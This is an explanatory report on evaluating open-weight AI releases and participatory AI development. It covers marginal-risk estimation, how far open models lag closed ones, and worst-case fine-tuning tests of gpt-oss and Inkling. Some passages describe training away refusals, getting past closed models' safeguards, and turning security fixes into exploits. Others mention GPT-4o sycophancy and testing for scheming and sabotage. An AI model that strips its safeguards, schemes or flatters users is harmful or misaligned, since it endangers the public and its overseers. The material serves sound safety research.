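# Evaluating open AI model release and participatory AI development

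## What open release and participatory development are, and what evaluating them means

An AI model is open-weight when its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. AI development is participatory when people outside the developer's team, such as the workers who will use a system or the residents it will affect, have a documented way to influence decisions about it. Advocates of both say that they spread control over AI beyond the firms that build it, open release by letting others hold the finished model and participation by giving others a say in how models are made and governed.

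### Weights, and what downloading them permits

A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, describes weights as the learned parameters laid over an architecture to produce an output from an input. Anyone who has the weights, a short program to run them and strong enough hardware can use the model without asking permission, inspect it and pass on copies. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to make it better at a minority language or at drafting legal documents. Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard, such as earlier training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

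Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, it can publish a full description of that data instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example that falls short of the definition. Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes the code for running the models but not the code for training them.

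Developers can keep a model secret, make it fully open, or choose something in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, including staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels and give examples. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic let programmers send requests to Claude 4 through an API, which lets one program call another, and OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5. None of these four companies released the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight. BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, also has its data and training code available, but its licence restricts some uses, so it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open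 source. A release must have no such restrictions to reach the last level.

### What changes for an evaluator

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models. More people have access to them, and users can customise them more deeply and run and adapt them on their own machines. The developer cannot withdraw the weights, and cannot monitor or moderate their use.

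Much of the benefit of open release comes from customisation and local use. A clinic, for example, can adapt a model to its own notes without sending patients' records to another company. But this freedom also means that the model people use may differ from the one an evaluator tested. An evaluator of a hosted service tests the model together with the company's filters, which is also what ordinary users get. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that any user of an open-weight model can leave the filters out and fine-tune the model until it behaves quite differently. The evaluator therefore has to judge how the model could behave after such changes as well as how it behaves at release.

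Mistakes also last longer when a model's weights are open. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. OpenAI could not withdraw that model in the same way. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but every existing download remains. So most of the evaluation has to happen before release, when nobody has seen how people will use the model.

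The lack of central monitoring also makes evaluation harder after release. A company that hosts its model can use its logs to count attempts at misuse and see which features people return to, but nobody holds such logs for an open-weight model. Their absence limits evidence of benefit as much as evidence of harm.

### Where participatory development comes from

Participatory AI is much younger than the idea behind it. Around 1960, Scandinavian unions and employers were discussing how to extend democratic principles into industry. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) traces what followed. In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to examine new technology from the workers' side. Its project ran from January 1971 to 1973 and produced technology agreements, textbooks and training programmes. DEMOS, a Swedish project of 1975 to 1979, proposed a model for negotiations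 between unions and management over the introduction of computers. DUE, in Denmark from 1977 to 1980, built up the unions' own expertise. These projects were openly partisan. In *Scandinavian Design*, which is based on his work in DEMOS and a later project, UTOPIA, Pelle Ehn explains that the researchers rejected the view that conflicts at work come from misunderstandings, and deliberately sided with the workers.

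Much of the technique of participatory design comes from UTOPIA (1981 to 1984), a project in which researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union set out to specify a computer system for newspaper page make-up and image processing. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the graphical workers, so the team built mock-ups, using paper boxes for the mouse and laser printer and large drawings for the screens. The workers could then show what they needed by going through the job, without having to describe their skills in words. Workshops, role-play and prototypes of this kind are still the usual tools of participatory design.

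A second root is participatory action research, a form of social research in which people who live with a problem help to lead a systematic inquiry into it and act on what they find. *Participatory Action Research* (Cornish, Breton and Moreno-Tabarez, 2023) describes its purpose as changing unequal and harmful social systems. The psychologist Kurt Lewin described the basic cycle of planning, action and fact-finding in 1946. He wrote that "research that produces nothing but books will not suffice" (quoted in *Community-academic partnerships in HIV-related research*). The name came from Orlando Fals Borda in Colombia, who argued that academics should work alongside marginalised communities, according to Participatory Methods' *Participatory Action Research*. This tradition overlaps with participatory design, but *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes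 the two by what participants shape. In participatory design they shape a technology and the arrangements around it, while in participatory action research they shape the inquiry itself, from the questions to the interpretation of the results.

### Where people can take part

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) counts a project as participatory only if it has a documented mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners can influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, its deployment or its oversight. User testing without such influence does not qualify, and neither does merely using public data. Researchers have proposed several scales for how much influence a mechanism gives participants.

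If a city is considering software to rank applications for housing aid, residents might help decide whether it should rank applications at all (the choice of problem). They might set terms for the developer's use of their records. During training they could help define what counts as urgent, and before launch they could test the model on cases they know to be difficult. After launch they might sit on a board that hears complaints.

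Mushkani coded 131 documented projects by stage and counted a project at every stage it listed. People took part in problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72, evaluation in 57, data collection in 37, training in 16 and model development in 9. In these projects, people mostly discussed aims and rules and seldom took part in the work that determines a model's behaviour. The searches were mainly in English and German and could find only material published online, so the figures may misrepresent the field. Few projects seem to involve people throughout development. According to *Co-Producing AI* (2025), developers often consult people during a single phase, and experts keep control of problem definition and deployment.

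### Safety, effectiveness and accountability

An evaluation of an open release or a participatory project can ask whether it is safe, whether it achieves what its promoters claimed, and who is accountable for it. These questions can have different answers, though arguments about AI often conflate them. For example, a model may add no danger because it is too weak to be much use, and a service may work well even though the people it harms have nobody to complain to.

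The Scandinavian projects show that good participation can fail to produce the result people wanted. In UTOPIA, graphical workers shaped the specification, and newspapers tested a pilot system based on it. Then the vendor ran short of capital, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig report that the application was never in regular use, though *Bringing Design to Software* says that a company that developed image-processing systems eventually bought it. Florence, a project with hospital nurses from 1984 to 1987, produced a pilot system that the hospital kept using after the project formally ended. Yet Bjerknes and Bratteteig deny that either project advanced workplace democracy, because each took the side of one occupation. They found that the work agreements UTOPIA approved barely reflected the interests of the women who typed up journalists' copy. Whether Florence succeeded therefore depends on whether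 its purpose was a usable system or a more democratic workplace.

Delgado and colleagues find the same split in the motives for participation generally. Some people want participation because they expect better outcomes, and others because they think those affected by a system have a right to a say in it. A process that changed nothing in the finished system has failed by the first standard. It may still have some value by the second, although people who had no chance to change anything could fairly object that they never had a say.

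Answering any of these questions requires a baseline, a stated situation to compare with. For safety, the usual baseline is the dangers that already exist, and the difference a release makes is called its marginal risk. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, an open model that repeats biological information available on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A model that people can fine-tune to make intimate images of a particular person creates a new one. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. An evaluator might compare an open release with no release, or with access through an API. In the second case, the evaluator has to check how well the API's defences work before calling the API safer.

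Judging effectiveness requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have had, such as a hosted model or the same system designed by experts alone. The early literature is weakest on this comparison. Ehn argues that skilled users improve the product, citing "some experiences" and the many expert designs that proved hard to use. That is a reasonable basis for trying participation, but it does not measure the effect, which would require comparing similar projects with and without the users.

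The baseline for accountability is who previously had to explain themselves, and to whom. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, in force from January 1977, obliged employers to negotiate with the local union before major changes in production, including new computer systems, and gave unions access to relevant documents. If the talks failed, the employer alone decided. Employers had to explain much more than before, but the gain was small compared with the shared control many union members had expected, and Ehn records their disappointment. For open weights, the baseline is a hosted model, where at least one company can be held responsible. When someone modifies downloaded weights and causes harm, Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held accountable. Casper and colleagues add that the model may have passed through many hands in several jurisdictions by then.

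### Openness without participation, and the reverse

A project can have either open release or participatory development without the other. Suppose a company wants to build a model that turns spoken consultations in a minority language into medical notes. It could do so in four ways.

| | No outside input | Outside input that affects decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The company trains the model on recordings it has bought, then publishes the weights. Speakers can correct the model's errors but had no say over the recordings. | A speakers' association sets the terms for the recordings, helps to choose the tests and agrees to publication of the weights. |
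| Closed weights | The company designs the model alone and sells it as a hosted service. | Nurses and patients decide which consultations the system may record, and can suspend its use. The company keeps the weights. |

Real projects are harder to place. Collective Constitutional AI, which *Co-Producing AI* cites as a case of stakeholder input, belongs at the lower right because Anthropic asked members of the American public for principles with which to train a language model but did not release its weights. BLOOM arguably belongs at the upper right because a large volunteer collaboration built it, though most of the volunteers were researchers. Placing a project in the left-hand column is difficult because a missing record of outside input does not prove that there was none, whereas anybody can check whether Llama 4's weights are available for download. Mushkani treats a claim of participation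 as insufficiently documented unless the record shows where and how people took part and what influence they had on decisions.

Open release and participatory development still belong in one assessment because advocates of both promise to give people other than the developer some control over how a model behaves. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who build on an open model can decide differently. Open release gives others that control after training. Participation offers it mostly before or during training, although oversight boards and complaint channels continue afterwards.

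However, open release and participation give people different kinds of control. Open weights let each holder decide about their own copy, provided they have the skill and hardware to change it. Participation gives people a say in one shared system, even if they have neither the skill nor the hardware. A nurse whose hospital runs the note-taking model gains little from being able to download it unless someone at the hospital will change it for her. When a project is both open and participatory, open release can also undermine what participants decided. The speakers' association may insist that the model refuse certain uses, but once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can try to train that refusal away.

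## Marginal risk: what a release adds to existing dangers

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. For one kind of misuse, expected harm is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage each success does. A release can change any of these numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim £5,000, so the expected harm is £100,000 a year. A new open-weight model might leave the success rate at 2% but make the fraud so easy that 3,000 people attempt it. Expected harm then rises to £300,000, and the marginal risk is £200,000 a year. A study that tested only whether the model raised the success rate would miss this increase. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps the people who prevent fraud more than the people who commit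 it.

Evaluators can only estimate the harm without the release, because they can't observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. Other developers would still have published models. If one of them would have released an equally useful model three months later, the first release accounts for only three months of extra fraud, or about £50,000.

### The six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues present a method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They apply it to two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software vulnerabilities, and digitally altered sexual images of people who did not consent to them.

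The evaluator first identifies the threat by specifying the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do so with what resources. Those who search for vulnerabilities range from lone hackers to states. Those who make the images are usually individuals or online groups, and they target people they know or public figures.

The second and third steps describe the risks and defences that exist without open models. Hackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Companies defended themselves by layering protections, patching flaws and paying outsiders to report bugs. People were also making fake sexual images before open models, with Photoshop and later with face-swapping tools, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000. Defences against these images were weak because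 the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely, though platforms could take down images they recognised.

The evaluator looks for evidence that open models add risk only at the fourth step. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability searches with an open model. There was plenty of evidence for the images. Once someone had fine-tuned an open generator to depict a particular person, even a novice could use it more easily than Photoshop, and several incidents had already caused clear harm.

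The fifth step considers how easily society could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Sexual images are much harder to stop because some of the generators run on an iPhone, although platforms can still remove the images and any models tailored to produce them. Finally, the evaluator states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in vulnerability detection but considerable risk in sexual imagery.

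Their conclusion about software assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The second assumption now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's researchers gave the model security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a research demonstration, and a closed model might have done the same, but the result makes the 2024 estimate a poor guide to current models.

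Defenders use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the previous model in Z.ai's series, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, since an exploit that exists before an update arrives leaves users no time to install the update.

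### What earlier studies had measured

Kapoor and colleagues also chose one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it on the six steps. They judged six of the studies incomplete. Most identified the threat clearly, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk and two only partial evidence.

In 2023, Gopal and colleagues studied whether untrained people could use a model to obtain a pandemic pathogen. They did not compare the model's help with what such people could find online or extract from a closed model by getting round its safeguards. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But a propagandist also has to run fake accounts and evade moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues think this probably costs far more than the writing.

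The one complete study was by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and explained that watermarks would not solve the problem because users had disabled them. They also identified harms that older material did not cause to the same degree, such as extra work for moderators and police, who must pick out the images that show real victims.

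Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study can still be right about the danger. They chose studies without requiring them to compare open models with anything else, and they reviewed only one study for each kind of misuse. Their review therefore shows that the evidence was limited in early 2024, but it does not establish how large the risks were.

Kapoor and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Evaluators still often omit such comparisons, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Models have improved a great deal since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to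 develop biological weapons. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

### Which baseline to use

An evaluator can compare a new open model with a world that has only web search, with the best closed model, or with the best open model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups these into "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous existing models. Its review of AI developers' safety policies found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used.

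In uplift studies, researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help, usually compared with using web search alone. This baseline tends to produce the largest estimate, because the measured improvement includes help people could already get from other models.

A July 2026 test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working exploit from a known flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2%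 for the leading American models, which are closed, and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 seems to add nothing compared with the closed models, and it adds almost eight percentage points compared with GLM-5.2. If the baseline is web search, the whole 32.2% score counts as added capability, and the added risk depends on how useful that capability is to an attacker.

The comparison with closed models probably understates the risk Kimi K3 adds, because the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards and would probably achieve less than 76.2%, though the test did not measure how much less. If that criminal would achieve less than 32.2%, Kimi K3 gives them something new even though better closed models exist. Evaluators who use a closed baseline therefore need to measure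 what an attacker can get from the closed service with its safeguards on.

Marginal risk also depends on a model's reliability and price. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. If that rate held and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation has no people watching for intruders, who would make repeated attempts riskier on a real network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run of this kind cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. With the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost about $46 and $1.19 respectively. A weaker model can still add to expected harm if it makes many more attempts affordable.

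A closed model used as the baseline can also change after the comparison. If criminals start to misuse it, its provider can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it, while every copy of the open model remains in use. An open model that added no risk when it was released may be the easiest source of a dangerous capability a year later. For this reason, the *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model only with other available models.

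### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models lag well behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare before a capability becomes available without safeguards. Several groups have measured the lag, usually by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the best open model and counting the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI measures how far open models trail the leading models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The best open model lagged by an average of four months. Its score was an average of 8 points lower, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

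AISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber skills in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because there were fewer simulations than short tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model's cyber skills to those of a closed model four months older and its overall ability to that of one six months older. The blogger yaroslavvb applied a similar method to another general index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

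| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
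| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Some of the variation comes from the rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so its researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required its best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

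The choice of benchmark matters as much. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or train it on the questions by accident, but they cannot easily do either with questions they have never seen. Across 17 benchmarks, open models matched closed models' scores about four to six months later when the questions were public, and eight to ten months later when they were private. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and the closed model Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. Part of the gap on private benchmarks may come from the testing itself, because evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

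All these estimates compare today's best open model with older closed ones by release date, and do not predict when an open model will match today's best closed model. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed model had already reached 60. Epoch AI says its figure may be too low, partly because companies keep some of their strongest models private.

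The trend is also unclear. The lag AISI measured in cyber skills, four to seven months, was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. On Epoch's general index, the lag grew from an average of three months in 2023–2025 to four months in 2026. For estimating marginal risk, the most useful figure is the lag in the skill an attacker would need. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so the lag in biology may be different.

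### How small increases add up

When each release is compared only with the models before it, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that a harmful project, such as an attack on a water company's network, succeeds 1% of the time. Ten developers then release better models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by a tenth. The first release raises it to 1.1%, the second to 1.21%, and the tenth to about 2.6%. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, since even the tenth release adds less than a quarter of a percentage point. But if criminals attempt 1,000 such projects, about 26 now succeed instead of 10.

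The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small marginal risks add up until someone unknowingly releases an unacceptably dangerous technology. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warn that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially, as it does in the example. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes OpenAI's decision to release its gpt-oss models after comparing them with existing ones, and calls that baseline "a moving target".

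The calculation holds only if each model is more useful to the attacker than the last. Ten releases of equal ability would leave the success rate near 1.1%, because an attacker who has one such model gains little from nine more. Defences may also improve between releases. The objection is therefore strongest where open models are improving quickly and defenders are slow to respond, as they may be at a water company with old equipment.

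Competition between companies can also weaken safety standards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines policies that let a company relax its precautions if a rival has already released something as dangerous. Doing so leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, probably increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. GovAI also points out that a single company relaxing its precautions could lead many others to do the same at once, so standards need not erode gradually.

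One response is to measure every later release against a baseline fixed at a set date. In the example, a rule that open models must not more than double the original 1% rate would block the eighth release, which would raise the rate to 2.14%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that fixed standards are clear and consistent, but objects that they could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It treats the choice between fixed and marginal baselines as an open question.

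A fixed baseline can also block a release when doing so would prevent almost no harm. Suppose the eighth developer ignores the rule and publishes its model anyway. A ninth developer whose model is no better would still fail the test, even though the eighth model is already public. Marginal risk is a more sensible basis for judging the ninth release, but it cannot establish whether total risk has become too high.

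Developers could keep comparing each release with existing models while a regulator reviews cumulative risk, comparing the current level with the original one every year or every few releases. In the example, a regulator reviewing risk after the fifth release would find a success rate of 1.6% while there was still time to act. AISI and CAISI already do part of this work through repeated tests, but those tests measure what models can do. Estimating harm would also require evidence about attackers and defences. A review can only affect later releases and give defenders a reason to prepare.

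The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) proposed a way to get that warning earlier. In 2024 it published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report required by an executive order that has since been revoked. The agency thought the evidence was too uncertain to extrapolate from and recommended that the government monitor open models while gathering better evidence. It suggested tracking "leading indicators", including the abilities of the best closed models, because open models were likely to match them within months or years. The organisations that advised the agency disagreed about how long this would take. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI six months to a year, while Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

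Better measurements of the lag between closed and open models have made this indicator more useful. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in cyber ability in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lag by four to seven months, comparable ones would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open developers will reproduce those jumps. NTIA also considered marginal risk extremely difficult to quantify, even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly.

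## Worst-case capability: testing a model after modification

An estimate of marginal risk starts from what a model can do. For an open-weight model, that includes what it can do after someone trains it further, connects it to other software, or runs it hundreds of times on the same task. Evaluators therefore try to estimate its worst-case capability, the most a capable adversary could get from the model after modifying it.

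### Why testing the released version is not enough

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI planned to release scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so its score was almost no evidence of what it knew. Human experts scored about 20%. After further training, the model no longer refused and scored higher than the experts.

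Let S(m) be the model's score after a modification m, and let M be the set of all modifications the adversary has the resources to make. Worst-case capability is the highest value of S(m) for any m in M. M includes leaving the model unchanged, so the released version's score is a lower bound on worst-case capability.

An evaluator who tries five modifications and reports the best result has a more useful lower bound, but a sixth might have done better, so experiments of this kind can't produce an upper bound. The evaluator can only argue that real adversaries are unlikely to do better because they have less money, skill or data. A larger budget adds options to M, so it can raise the maximum but never lower it.

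Casper and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning, done with no harmful intent, can also bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe when released. They use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that standard tests miss but a simple change to the model would reveal.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether an adversary could raise the model to what the company calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third category, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought the model was far from High there and that a little more training would not bring it much closer.

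OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This adversary could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

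The team compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get by evading o3's safeguards. The table shows how the modified gpt-oss performed on the four main biology tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
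|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Significantly higher |

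SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues summarise all this by saying that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3. That is fair for most of the individual tests, but the two models were close on some. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that SecureBio found the modified version less reliable and less thorough than o3.

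Training for cybersecurity changed much less. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the modified model improved slightly, within what chance could explain, and scored three points below o3. In five simulated network attacks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals did not help. The model also failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and extra hacking training did little to fix them.

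OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. The company found that at least one existing open model nearly matched the modified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability of open models, but would not substantially advance it. They said the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract of the conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) replaced that statement with a judgement that the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

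### What happens when the reference model is overtaken

OpenAI and others have since released much stronger models than o3. On SWE-Bench Verified, the public set of programming problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% in August 2025, and o3 performed similarly. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports scores on the same test of 82.2% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol and about 80% for three open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The companies may have run the test differently, and newer models may have seen some of the problems in training, but o3 is clearly no longer among the leading models.

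Wallace and colleagues used o3 partly as a measure of danger. If OpenAI was right that o3 was below High, a model that does worse than o3 on the relevant tests is probably below High too, and later progress in other models does not change that. They also used o3 to represent what an adversary could already get from a closed model. It is out of date for that purpose because an adversary in 2026 has better models, including open ones, so gpt-oss probably adds less risk now than when it came out.

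A lower score than o3's would be reassuring for a new open model, but a higher score would not show whether the model had reached High, because OpenAI considered o3's level acceptable and nobody outside the company knows how far above it High begins. To interpret a higher score, the evaluator would need a published threshold or a comparison with a model that had reached High. OpenAI was already treating one product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it released gpt-oss.

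### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and sound, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. The company released those weights on 30 July and described its assessments of both models the next day in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

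The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills, including weapons and hacking, and a broad range of other misuse. They also included harmful requests paired with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for behaviour that could put a model beyond human control, such as scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities, and the model card mentions versions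 with their refusals suppressed.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It accepted that a model no more capable than others could still add risk by making a harmful ability easier to use. So it also considered how easily people could obtain and customise Inkling, and whether its handling of images and sound affected the risk.

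Inkling-Small shows why ease of use deserves separate attention. At full precision, Inkling needs 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors, while a compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on two. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports a higher SWE-Bench Verified score for the smaller model, 80.2% against 77.6%. For programming tasks at least, an adversary with little hardware may lose no capability by using the smaller model.

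Thinking Machines tested for more kinds of harm than Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, but drew a narrower conclusion. OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss had reached a particular level of danger and whether it added to what open models could do. Thinking Machines' conclusion covers only the second question, so it would hold even if existing open models were already very dangerous and Inkling merely matched them.

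The evidence in the model card is also thin. It reports that the released version of Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT and 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which both test how well a model withholds harmful help. The card gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals, so readers can't use it to judge how dangerous those versions were or how hard the company tried to make them dangerous.

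### How rare such tests are

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results, but anyone comparing open models had almost no published results to use.

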